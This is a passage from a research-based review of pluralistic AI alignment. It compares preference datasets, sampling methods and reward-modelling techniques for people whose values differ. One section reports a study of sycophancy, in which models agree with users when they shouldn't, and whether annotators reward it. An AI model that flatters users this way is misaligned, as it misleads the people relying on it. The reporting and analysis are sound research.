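In their profiles, participants largely agreed that model answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving each an average importance score of 86 to 89 out of 100, with little spread. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average score of 54 and wide variation.

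Because the ratings come with participants' profiles, researchers can compare groups or try to predict what one person will like. But participants wrote their own prompts, so two people's ratings may differ because they asked different questions or saw different models. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical prompts, including one in which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within such clusters, but 14 people who saw answers from different models are too few to show how believers and non-believers differ.

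The language requirement also limits what the dataset can show about other countries. A Brazilian who signs up for an English-language study may have different preferences than one who speaks only Portuguese.

Recruiting different people also changed the questions in the dataset. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people talked more about elections, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region.

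### Different people, different winners

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by imagining someone who moves from model to model, usually towards one that people had rated higher than the current one. A model's score is the share of time this person spends there. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. Llama 7B dropped seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

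Some of this movement is chance. When the team repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models came out almost level, so a move of seven places in one region is weak evidence about that region. It is also unclear how much of the movement reflects differences in values. Participants rated refusals lower and, to a lesser extent, answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." They rated longer answers higher, as well as ones that ended with a question. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

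The team also simulated letting a few people choose one model for everybody. It drew groups from the US sample, found each group's highest-rated model, and calculated how well that model suited other participants. Smaller groups more often picked a worse model. Groups of a hundred men chose worse models for the population than groups of a hundred people drawn from the full sample. Groups of a hundred white participants appeared to choose models that raised average satisfaction across the population but were worse for people who weren't white.

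The most popular model won only 45% of the time when US participants saw it alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. That is plausible, though the other 55% of choices don't all reflect different tastes, since a generally good model can write a poor answer to a particular prompt.

### Training on one group's ratings

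While PRISM's rankings compare finished models, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained new ones on different people's ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2026). Their 1,095 participants, about half in the USA and half in Germany, rated answers to prompts about gender. Many of the prompts came from collections designed to provoke bad behaviour from models. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", giving 27,375 ratings in total.

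Unlike in HH and PRISM, every answer had at least two raters, with an average of 3.1. Their ratings differed in 85% of cases, including those where the only gap was between "agree" and "strongly agree". By comparison, three people answering at random would differ 96% of the time.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, so if 50% of women call an answer toxic, about 45% of men do. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 44% higher among Black participants than white ones, and 27% higher among conservatives than liberals. If 50% of white participants and 50% of liberals gave the higher rating, about 59% of Black participants and 56% of conservatives would.

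The extended version of the paper (2025) lists 70 such comparisons between groups. Seven had a p-value of 0.01 or less, and chance alone would produce about one. So some of the differences are real, but most demographic traits made no detectable difference to most ratings. None of the differences between Germans and Americans was significant.

The team then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from opposing groups, and repeated this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

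| Source of the training ratings | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small, at 3.5 to 5 points out of 100, and none carried over to the quality that the ratings didn't cover. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison by ethnicity used at most 690 ratings from each group.

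The scores for emotional awareness are hard to interpret because a single model, GPT-4o-mini, gave them all. Black and white participants had rated the original answers differently, so they may define emotional awareness differently. Black readers might have preferred the model that GPT-4o-mini scored lower. Two experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with about 85% of them, but the team didn't ask members of each group to rate the model trained on their own group's ratings.

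People within a group also disagreed a good deal. The six groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure of agreement about toxicity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training only on women's ratings therefore still combines ratings from women who disagree with one another.

### Combining ratings that conflict

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues kept the same raters and changed only how they combined the toxicity ratings before training. The table shows how far toxicity fell compared with the untrained models.

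| Rule for combining ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating (majority vote) | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging, which also combines each answer's ratings into one number, achieved 95% of the reduction that keeping every rating did. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against majority vote than for preserving disagreement.

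Majority vote probably did poorly because about three raters chose among five options, which often leaves no majority. If they answer "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", the rule picks one of the three at random, whereas the average rounds to "neutral". That would explain why the rule did hardly better than a single rater, and majority vote might do better with thirty raters. The unanimous rule may have done poorly for lack of data, since it kept only about 15% of the answers, roughly 260, compared with 5,475 separate ratings when the team kept everything.

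For toxicity, keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the 0.035 difference between using women's and men's ratings. This suggests that if a developer recruits a gender-balanced panel and then takes a majority vote, the vote could worsen the results by more than the gender balance changes them. The comparison is rough, because the models trained on one gender's ratings had less data, and other groups may differ more than men and women do.

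The number of points on the rating scale also mattered. When Ali and colleagues converted the five-point ratings to three points, the reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.225, and with two points it fell to 0.198. This suggests that HH lost useful information when Bai and colleagues discarded the strength of preferences. But Ali and colleagues converted existing ratings instead of collecting new ones, and people given only two options might have used them differently.

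The last experiment compared methods of training on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO cut toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO cut toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. Using DPO on the toxicity ratings alone cut toxicity by 0.243, so adding the second goal made the reduction in toxicity smaller.

All of these figures come from "uncensored" models, which had a lot of toxicity to reduce, so the effects on an ordinary assistant would probably be smaller. A less toxic model also isn't necessarily more pluralistic. Each rule produced a single model for everybody, and the team didn't test whether raters in the minority liked it any better.

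### Choosing from what is on the screen

Recruiting different people or keeping all their ratings does not give them any new answers to rate. HH's workers chose between two answers from Anthropic's own models. PRISM's participants saw answers from up to four models at once, but Zhang and colleagues found that these answers also varied little in the values they expressed.

Ali and colleagues did more to vary the answers. They had one small model answer either without special instructions or as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. Raters therefore saw opinions most assistants wouldn't give unprompted. But the researchers had chosen the perspectives, and a participant who wanted marriage advice based on her faith could only give low ratings to answers that lacked it.

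PRISM included a text box after each conversation where participants could say what had been missing, and one complained that the model hadn't asked any questions. Standard preference training uses the ratings and ignores these comments. If a mourner saw only secular replies and wrote that she had wanted a prayer, the model would learn only which of those replies she rated highest.

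## Experiments with candidate answers made to differ

Zhang and colleagues tried to get the missing answers into the candidate set by changing how the model writes it. They tested their method, negatively correlated (NC) sampling, by counting how often the candidate sets covered a wider range of values and by training models on those sets. They then used NC sampling to collect a large preference dataset from people in five countries.

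### What negative correlation means

In temperature sampling, the model writes each answer without seeing the others. If a reply has a 96% chance of being secular, the second reply has that same chance whatever the first one was. Under NC sampling, a secular first reply makes a secular second reply less likely. For two similar answers i and j that could appear in a candidate set, this means

P(i and j both appear) < P(i appears) × P(j appears)

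With independent choices, the two sides would be equal.

Zhang and colleagues cite *determinantal point processes* as a precedent. These are probability models for choosing a varied selection from a larger collection, such as a few photographs from an album. The name comes from the determinant, a number calculated from a square table. For two items, the table has their chances of selection, p₁ and p₂, on one diagonal and a measure of their similarity, s, in the other two corners. The determinant is the chance of selecting both:

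P(both) = p₁p₂ − s²

Suppose two secular replies with similarity s each have a 50% chance of selection. If s is 0, the process treats them as unrelated and selects both 25% of the time, as if it chose each independently. If s is 0.4, it selects both only 9% of the time (0.25 − 0.16). If s is 0.5, it treats them as duplicates and never selects both. A spiritual reply with a similarity of 0 to either one can still appear alongside it 25% of the time.

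A determinantal point process can only select from existing answers, so it can't add a spiritual reply to a pool of secular ones. It also needs a similarity score for each pair of answers, and embeddings don't reliably show whether two answers express the same values. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by having the model write a varied set of answers.

### Asking one model for four answers

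Their prompt begins, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The rest only specifies how to mark where each answer starts. Because the model writes all four answers in one piece of text, the earlier ones affect the word probabilities in the later ones. After a secular reply, the instruction to represent diverse values makes another secular reply less likely.

Verbalized sampling also prompts a model for several answers at once, but it requests their probabilities and doesn't mention values. The closest earlier method that Zhang and colleagues cite is by Hayati and colleagues (2024), who prompted a model for varied opinions that agreed or disagreed with a given statement. NC sampling extends the idea to any user message.

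One test message was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When GPT-4o answered it four times independently, every reply began "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. With the NC prompt, one reply suggested the user might need a break or some human connection, another offered to talk through the task, a third proposed working on it for just five minutes, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity.

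The prompt doesn't always work this well. All four of Qwen2.5's NC replies agreed to chat, and none pressed the user to start work first. One of Llama's replies began "As someone who values productivity", which is an odd opening for a chatbot. When the team later collected data from people, it instructed the model to leave out openings that announce a perspective.

### How much coverage improved

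Zhang and colleagues measured coverage on everyday chatbot prompts, using GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. The first two columns of figures below are averages across the models they tested, and the last column is calculated from those averages.

| Value | Four independent answers | Four NC answers | Independent answers needed to match NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% | About 23 |
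| Survival | 30% | 53% | About 9 |

The figure of 23 assumes that answers are independent and that each has probability p of expressing traditional values. The probability that none of four answers does so is (1 − p)⁴. Coverage of 15% means that (1 − p)⁴ = 0.85, so p is about 4%. With n answers, coverage of 60% requires 0.96ⁿ = 0.4, so n is about 23. The same calculation for survival values gives p = 8.5%.

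This assumes that p is the same for every prompt and every model. If it varies, researchers would need more than 23 answers. In the extreme case, 15% of prompts would always produce a traditional answer and the rest never would, so extra draws wouldn't help. Even 23 would be far too many for an annotator to read and compare for each prompt.

The prompt doesn't mention religion, authority or security, so it didn't simply name the values being tested. Zhang and colleagues also report that the better-covered values, secular-rational and self-expression, didn't lose coverage. But even with NC sampling, 40% of candidate sets had no traditional answer.

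The exact percentages depend on how GPT-4o classified the answers. On answers that the researchers had labelled, it was right about traditional and secular-rational values 80% to 84% of the time, depending on the language. If it mistook 4% of other answers for traditional ones, those mistakes alone would produce coverage of 15%, so the true starting point may be lower, but mistakes at that rate couldn't produce coverage of 60%.

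### Training on three kinds of candidate set

Wider coverage helps only if models can learn from it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took opening messages from PRISM, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and compared three sources of candidate answers:

- Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, answered each message four times independently at a temperature of 1.
- PRISM's original answers came from its pool of 21 models.
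- The same Llama model wrote four answers together with the NC prompt.

GPT-4o then labelled the data in place of human annotators. For each of four values (traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression), it compared every pair of answers in a set. An answer got 1 point for expressing the value more strongly than the other answer and half a point for a tie. The answer with the most points became the chosen answer.

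Suppose GPT-4o is used to check four replies to the mourner for traditional values. If one reply is spiritual and the others are equally secular, the spiritual reply gets 3 points and the others get 1 each. If all four are equally secular, each gets 1.5 points and one is arbitrarily given the label.

The team adapted two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. *Prompt steering* involves no training and puts ten prompts with their chosen answers into the model's instructions. The other three methods were SFT, DPO and GRPO, with the last two applied after SFT. GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change in the value being tested.

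The table averages the published win rates over the two models and the three training methods.

| Value the training aimed for | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, NC answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as a jump from close to chance to around 70–90%. That is a fair summary for three of the values, although individual results ranged from 64% to 96%. For secular-rational values, the NC results were only 55% to 70%. Llama's answers were already mostly secular, which may have left little room for improvement, but this can't be the whole explanation because they also leaned towards self-expression, where the gain was large.

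"Close to chance" also slightly understates how well training on independent answers can work. With PRISM's original answers, training for survival values produced win rates of 60% to 65%, so the variety among the 21 models was of some use for training.

Prompt steering gave mixed results. With NC examples, it raised the win rate for self-expression to 77% on the smaller model and 86% on the larger one, but for traditional values only to 53% and 59%. For survival values, the smaller model scored 43%, so the examples moved it slightly the wrong way. PRISM's answers did better, at 49%. NC sampling came first in the other 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model, but this one is an exception to the team's claim of improvement across all methods and values.

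The GRPO results are hard to compare directly because the team used different penalties for moving away from the starting model. With a weak penalty, models trained on PRISM's answers for traditional or survival values could collapse into replying "no" to almost everything, so the team raised it. Models trained on NC answers often had a weaker penalty, which gave them more freedom to change. But the difference in penalties doesn't explain the whole advantage of NC answers. When the smaller model was trained for traditional values with the same penalty on both kinds of Llama answers, its win rate was 83% with NC answers and 51% with independent ones.

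### Why one model did better than 21

Adding models doesn't help much if they all tend to give the same answers. If every model has a 4% chance of giving a traditional answer, a set of four answers from four different models has a 15% chance of including a traditional one, the same as four answers from a single model. More models would help if their defaults differed. If 5 of the 21 always gave traditional answers and the other 16 never did, four models chosen at random would include at least one of the five about 70% of the time.

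The experiment also supports Zhang and colleagues' view that models can already express the missing values. The same Llama model wrote both the independent and the NC answers, so the extra variety came from the instructions.

The comparison with the 21 models is weaker evidence for NC sampling than the comparison between the two sets of Llama answers, because the PRISM answers came from different models and were also sampled differently. PRISM's pool included older and smaller models such as Llama 7B. PRISM also limited answers to 256 tokens, though the team applied the same limit when testing models trained on those answers.

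### GPT-4o as both annotator and examiner

GPT-4o, rather than a person, labelled the training data and scored the results. On 120 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, its accuracy was 86% for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. A model could in principle have raised its score by learning GPT-4o's quirks instead of the values.

Zhang and colleagues reply that they deliberately used the same judge to label the answers and to test the models. They wanted to know whether a model could learn the judge's preferences, whatever these were, from each kind of candidate set. Models trained on independent answers mostly couldn't, even though the judge testing them had also labelled their training data.

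This reply defends the negative result well. If training can't recover the preferences of one labeller that applies a single standard thousands of times, it is unlikely to recover those of people, who are less consistent. The reply defends the positive result less well, because a high score from GPT-4o doesn't show that people with traditional values would prefer the new answers.

Some of the published examples make this a practical worry. In one, the smaller Llama model, steered towards secular-rational values with NC examples, was asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food. It began "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and twice called itself a critical thinker. Its main points were that organic farming has environmental benefits and that scientists consider genetically modified food safe. The version steered with independent answers made the same points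 without announcing its values. If GPT-4o rewards a model for such announcements, the win rate can rise without much change in the advice.

The win rates also don't measure whether the answers were helpful or accurate. Zhang and colleagues intended the experiment as a test of the data, and don't recommend releasing models trained towards only one of these values.

### Diverse values or stereotypes?

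A model asked for "diverse values" has to use its own idea of what people value. That idea may be inaccurate, since models in the survey studies sometimes relied on stereotypes when asked to answer for a country. An NC set could therefore contain a pious reply that few religious people would want.

The coverage test wouldn't detect this. The judge's instructions describe survival values partly as low trust, low tolerance and an ethnocentric outlook. An answer that caricatured people who care about economic security could therefore count as good coverage, even though someone who just wants a steady job might find it insulting.

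When the team surveyed people in five countries, many participants chose replies that Llama had written to express particular values, which is some evidence that people want such answers. But the researchers had hand-picked those replies for being distinct and plausible, and NC sampling doesn't include that check.

Zhang and colleagues call their positive result comparatively weak because they measured it only on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. A model might capture disagreements over religion and economic security but miss those over humour, privacy or how blunt to be. They note that their sample answers, such as the replies about procrastination, often differ in ways that don't fit the two dimensions, but they didn't measure how often.

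The paper also didn't compare NC sampling with more sophisticated ways of increasing variety. It names several that future work could adapt, including the Diverse Preference Optimization method described earlier, and suggests writing answers in another language and translating them back. It also didn't test a simpler prompt that asks for four different answers without mentioning values. That would have shown how much of the gain came from writing the answers together and how much from the word "values". The training test used only Llama models, although the coverage test included models from several companies.

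### The Community Alignment dataset

The team's dataset, *Community Alignment*, uses people instead of a model as judges. In a 2025 workshop abstract, Zhang and colleagues reported almost 200,000 comparisons. A second round of collection that autumn brought the final version to 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the USA, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

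Each annotator chose among four answers from Llama 3.3 and then continued the conversation for one to three more turns. In the first turn, three answers came from NC sampling and the fourth was Llama's default reply. In later turns, all four came from NC sampling. Annotators had instructions to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

Annotators explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons. One preferred a reply for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. In PRISM, participants usually commented only after a conversation ended, so their remarks are harder to connect to particular choices. If researchers find a way to train on written reasons, they could also learn when an annotator wanted something that none of the four answers offered.

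Two other features of Community Alignment help researchers study disagreement. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, so researchers can check whether someone's choices follow a pattern. And for 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can compare their choices directly, which HH and PRISM don't allow.

Ten people are enough to show that opinions differ but not to measure the split precisely. If 40% of a population prefers a spiritual reply, a random group of ten will include two or fewer such people about 17% of the time, making the preference look at most half as common as it is.

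To let several people judge the same answers, the team used Llama to draft 1,146 prompts in English and had professionals translate them. It instructed Llama to avoid politics, physical health, civil rights, and mental or emotional health, which would probably have ruled out a message like the mourner's. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, and their instructions encouraged them to discuss religion, family or politics. But only the prepared prompts allow direct comparisons between people, and they leave out much of what people disagree about most.

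All the answers also came from a single model, Llama, so the candidate sets probably lack any outlook that Llama tends to omit when generating diverse values.

### Who took part

Zhang and colleagues had hoped their annotators would match each country's AI users in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but they didn't. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were aged 18 to 34. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The team therefore also published smaller, balanced groups totaling 2,215 people. These groups match each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity to within 10 percentage points, and mostly to within 5.

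The balanced groups still don't match the population on education or politics. About 82% of all Indian annotators had finished a post-secondary degree. In the USA, 33% of annotators described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. In Italy, the figures were 27% and 9%, although half of the Italians declined to say or didn't think of themselves in those terms. NC sampling may show annotators more traditional answers, but the dataset could still understate how many people want them.

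Annotators also needed some English, because the task instructions were in English and the company that managed them wanted to check their written reasons. So although Community Alignment includes choices between Portuguese answers, it leaves out Brazilians who speak only Portuguese, as PRISM does.

The dataset covers only five countries, which the team lists as a limitation. The team also suggests that future researchers collect users' preferences as they go along instead of in a fixed dataset, which might provide as much information with fewer choices.

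### What later studies found in the choices

Two studies have since analysed the dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked whether annotators reward *sycophancy*, models' tendency to agree with users when they shouldn't. The work comes from Meta, which also produced the dataset, and three of its authors worked on both, so it isn't an independent check. The researchers used a Gemini model to rate how far each answer agreed with a claim the user had made, then compared chosen and rejected answers. They also included HH and Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers.

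| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way researchers collect preferences affects which ones they find. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick a favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values. The datasets also differ in their prompts and annotators, so the comparison can't show that NC sampling caused the difference.

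The method is limited because a set of answers can differ in the values it expresses and still be uniform in other ways that matter to users. In 70% of the Community Alignment pairs, the two answers agreed with the user to the same extent, so the annotator's choice couldn't show whether they wanted a model that contradicts people more.

The other study is independent and more discouraging. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether individual tastes in the dataset help to predict people's choices. They took 200 annotators who had used English, with a median of 225 pairs of answers each, and fitted a reward with two parts:

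score for person u = score shared by everyone + personal adjustment for u

They then predicted choices kept out of the fitting. An existing reward model got 64% right and the new one about 67%. The whole improvement came from the shared score, since removing the personal adjustments changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was much the same for the annotators with the most data. For 60 people the model hadn't seen, fitting an adjustment to five of their pairs lowered the accuracy by about one point.

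The method can detect individual tastes when they are strong. On invented users with conflicting preferences, personal scores were right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared score. Eldagla and colleagues stress that real people's preferences could be weaker than these, or take a form that the method can't represent. The method relies on one reward model's numerical summary of each answer, which may contain more about general quality than about values.

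Their result and the training experiment are compatible. GPT-4o looked for a single value in thousands of candidate sets, but an annotator might choose one answer for its warmth, the next for its accuracy and a third for its respect for her religion. NC sampling lets her express that religious preference, but a model still has to separate it from her other reasons, usually using fewer than a hundred of her choices.

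## Methods that learn several preferences from one dataset

Eldagla and colleagues tested personal adjustments, one of several replacements for the single score. Other researchers have tried a range of scores for each answer, a set of reward models, and separate scores for groups that an algorithm finds in the data. Most of these methods date from 2023 to 2025, and their developers often tested them on simulated preferences or on data with a built-in conflict.

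These methods differ in how they handle the earlier example, in which 60 of 100 annotators always prefer the secular reply to the mourner and 40 always prefer the spiritual one.

### A range of scores for each answer

In *distributional preference learning* (DPL), Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a whole distribution of scores. In the simpler version, this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To predict a choice, the model draws a score from each answer's curve, and the higher score wins:

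P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training adjusts the means and spreads together to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability for the recorded choices.

DPL can determine the spreads only from votes on several pairs, because on one pair a small gap between narrow curves predicts the same 60/40 vote as a large gap between wide ones. Suppose people also compare both replies with a careless secular reply, which nearly everyone thinks is worse than the good secular one. The 40% who prefer the spiritual reply still choose it over either secular reply, and the other 60% never do, so it wins 40% of the votes against each. Giving each reply a single score can't fit these votes, because the good and careless replies would need equal scores even though nearly everyone prefers the good one. DPL can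 fit the votes closely with means of 1 for the good reply and 0 for the careless one, each with a spread of 0.3, and a mean of −2 with a spread of 10 for the spiritual reply. The spiritual reply's predicted win rates are then 38% against the good reply and 42% against the careless one, and its wide spread marks it as divisive.

A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, so it can put 40% of the spiritual reply's probability near the top and 60% near the bottom. Neither version records who holds which view. Because DPL draws each reply's score independently, it also cannot represent the fact that the same 40 people would like two different prayers.

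Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH, whose annotators had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They calculated what share of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than the spread within each answer's distribution. With the bell-curve version of DPL, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. DPL had detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels showing which one each annotator used.

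The team then scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, to penalise answers that might be very bad by one criterion. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. With this cautious scoring, the version of DPL that uses a fixed list of scores did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The same caution would be bad for the mourner, because the spiritual reply's 1st percentile is about −25, so even the careless secular reply, at −0.7, would beat it.

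### A score for each person

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, keep track of who made each choice. They adapt the *ideal-point model* from psychology, in which every answer is a point in space, every person has an ideal point, and people prefer the answer nearer to theirs:

P_i(A preferred to B) = h(d(B, a_i)² − d(A, a_i)²), where a_i = Σ_k w_ik p_k

Here d is the distance in a space that the model learns, and h turns the difference into a probability. Person i's ideal point, a_i, is a weighted average of a few shared "prototypes", p_k. Training fits the space, prototypes and weights to best predict each person's choices.

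In the example, suppose the secular reply is at 0 on a line, the mixed reply at 0.5 and the spiritual reply at 1. With prototypes at 0 and 1, the 60 people who prefer the secular reply have all their weight on the first prototype, and the 40 who prefer the spiritual reply have all theirs on the second. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal point of 0.3, which is closest to the mixed reply, so she would like that reply best. The model has to learn only the weights for a new user, which may take just a few of that user's choices.

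*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) treats a person's taste as a hidden variable that affects the reward. It uses some of the person's choices to estimate a probability distribution over that variable. For example, the choices might show that someone probably, but not certainly, prefers spiritual replies.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on artificial disagreement by adding colour filters to pairs of images and inventing two groups of users with different favourite colours. PAL predicted 95.2% of these users' choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with one shared preference. On real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, PAL's accuracy was about the same with one prototype (59.3%), five (59.7%) and ten (59.5%).

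Chen and colleagues attribute weak results to the data, because many projects give annotators strict rules for judging answers, which leaves little room for personal taste. In one large set of image preferences, different people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. But strict rules can't explain why Eldagla and colleagues found almost no gain on Community Alignment, whose annotators were told to follow their own opinions.

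### A set of reward models that matches the votes

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, worry that personal models may rest on strong assumptions about hidden tastes and create echo chambers. They instead train a small set of reward models, each with a weight α_j, and compare the set's "vote" on each pair of answers with the human vote:

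p̂(A, B) = Σ_j α_j · [r_j(A) > r_j(B)]

The bracket is 1 if reward model j scores A higher and 0 otherwise. Training aims to minimise the average of (p̂ − p)², where p is the share of people who prefer A. In the example, two reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give an error of zero. A single reward model that only picks winners must predict that either everyone or no one prefers A, so its error is at least 0.4², or 0.16.

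A set can represent a group with fewer reward models than people. If the set copied the preferences of k people chosen at random, the expected error on a 60/40 pair would be 0.24/k, or 0.03 with eight people. Halpern and colleagues prove that an average error of ε can be achieved with a number of reward models at most proportional to 1/ε. Finding a set with no error is computationally hard, even for one prompt with exact vote shares. Their practical method trains one reward model on the vote shares, trains the next on the remaining error, and readjusts the weights each time.

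The experiments used sets of up to eight reward models on four datasets, three with human votes and one with votes derived from models' scores. On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to get a lower error than any single model that only picks the winning answer could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six models.

That baseline is easy to beat, because a standard Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60% vote exactly. The practical advantage of a set of rewards is that a developer can train a separate language model on each, including one that gives the spiritual reply. Halpern and colleagues didn't train those language models, but they found that the reward models ranked the same 100 sampled answers to a prompt differently.

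### Protecting the worst-served group

A developer who needs one language model for everybody still has to decide how to combine the scores. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, choose the model that does best for whichever group it serves worst. With r_u as group u's reward, training tries to maximise

min_u Σ π(y) r_u(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. To find the groups, an algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its members' choices, and repeats. After that, each round of language-model training favours the group that is currently worst off.

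Suppose the replies to the mourner have these benefits:

| Reply | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Average | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Spiritual | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Ignoring the penalty, maximising the average selects the secular reply, while the max-min rule selects the mixed one.

The rule ignores group size. If 99 people wanted the secular reply and one wanted the spiritual reply, it would still select the mixed one, and 99 people would each lose 0.45 so that one could gain 0.55. *MPO* (2025) relates the rule to methods that weight each group's reward. In those terms, max-min shifts weight towards the worst-off group, so a very small group can count as much as everyone else.

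Chakraborty and colleagues reply that ordinary training fails small groups badly. They prove a lower bound on a group's loss under a single reward, and the bound rises as the group's share of the population shrinks. In their experiment with two simulated groups, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal in size. When the first group was ten times larger than the second, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. A developer could ignore groups below some minimum size, but would have to justify the cutoff. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats as normative the question of what it means to align a model with "the people" when their preferences differ.

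The max-min rule also needs a common scale for different groups' benefits, which comparisons alone can't supply. Choices reveal only the gaps between a group's scores, so adding 5 to every score for the 40 wouldn't change any predicted choice, but it could change which group looks worst off.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the results on 50 prompts. For one pair of groups at a ratio of ten to one, training on a single reward gave win rates over the starting model of 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority. With max-min, the rates were 57.5% and 60%. The majority did no worse under max-min in this test, but a difference of two or three points means little with only 50 prompts.

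### Are the hidden groups real?

The grouping algorithm in MaxMin-RLHF sorted all the simulated users correctly by its fourth round. This was a favourable test, because GPT-4 had played two clearly defined types of user. Real annotators may not fall into two types, but an algorithm set to find two groups will still divide them, perhaps by the answer length they prefer.

Finding real groups is even harder without knowing who made each choice. Suppose people also split 60/40 on whether advice about a quarrel with a father should weigh the arguments or stress respect for him. The 40% who want respect could be the same people who want a spiritual reply to the mourner, or entirely different people. The vote shares would be the same either way. Halpern and colleagues accept that infinitely many populations could produce the same votes, but reply that their set only needs to match the votes, not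 recover the groups. That is enough for showing a range of replies to one message. But a user who picks a model because she likes its prayers may then get advice about her father that she doesn't want.

They also doubt that demographic groups would be better, since people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Ali and colleagues likewise found considerable disagreement among people of the same gender or ethnicity.

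Small samples add noise. For example, if a population is split 60/40, four randomly chosen annotators will agree unanimously about 16% of the time. Halpern and colleagues show that this noise adds the same amount to every set's expected error, so with enough comparisons it doesn't change which set is best. Pooling across prompts helps less when estimating one person's taste. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, learning several preferences from too few choices per person could reduce accuracy.

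Attempts to exclude extreme views can also exclude small groups. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to drop reward models that differ from people's choices unusually often. If the cutoff is three times the lowest possible rate of disagreement, both reward models in the 60/40 example would survive. But if 10% of people disagreed with the other 90% on every question, the majority's reward model would differ from 10% of choices, which would put the cutoff at 30%. The minority's would differ from 90%, so the rule would remove it.

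### Strength of preference in three human datasets

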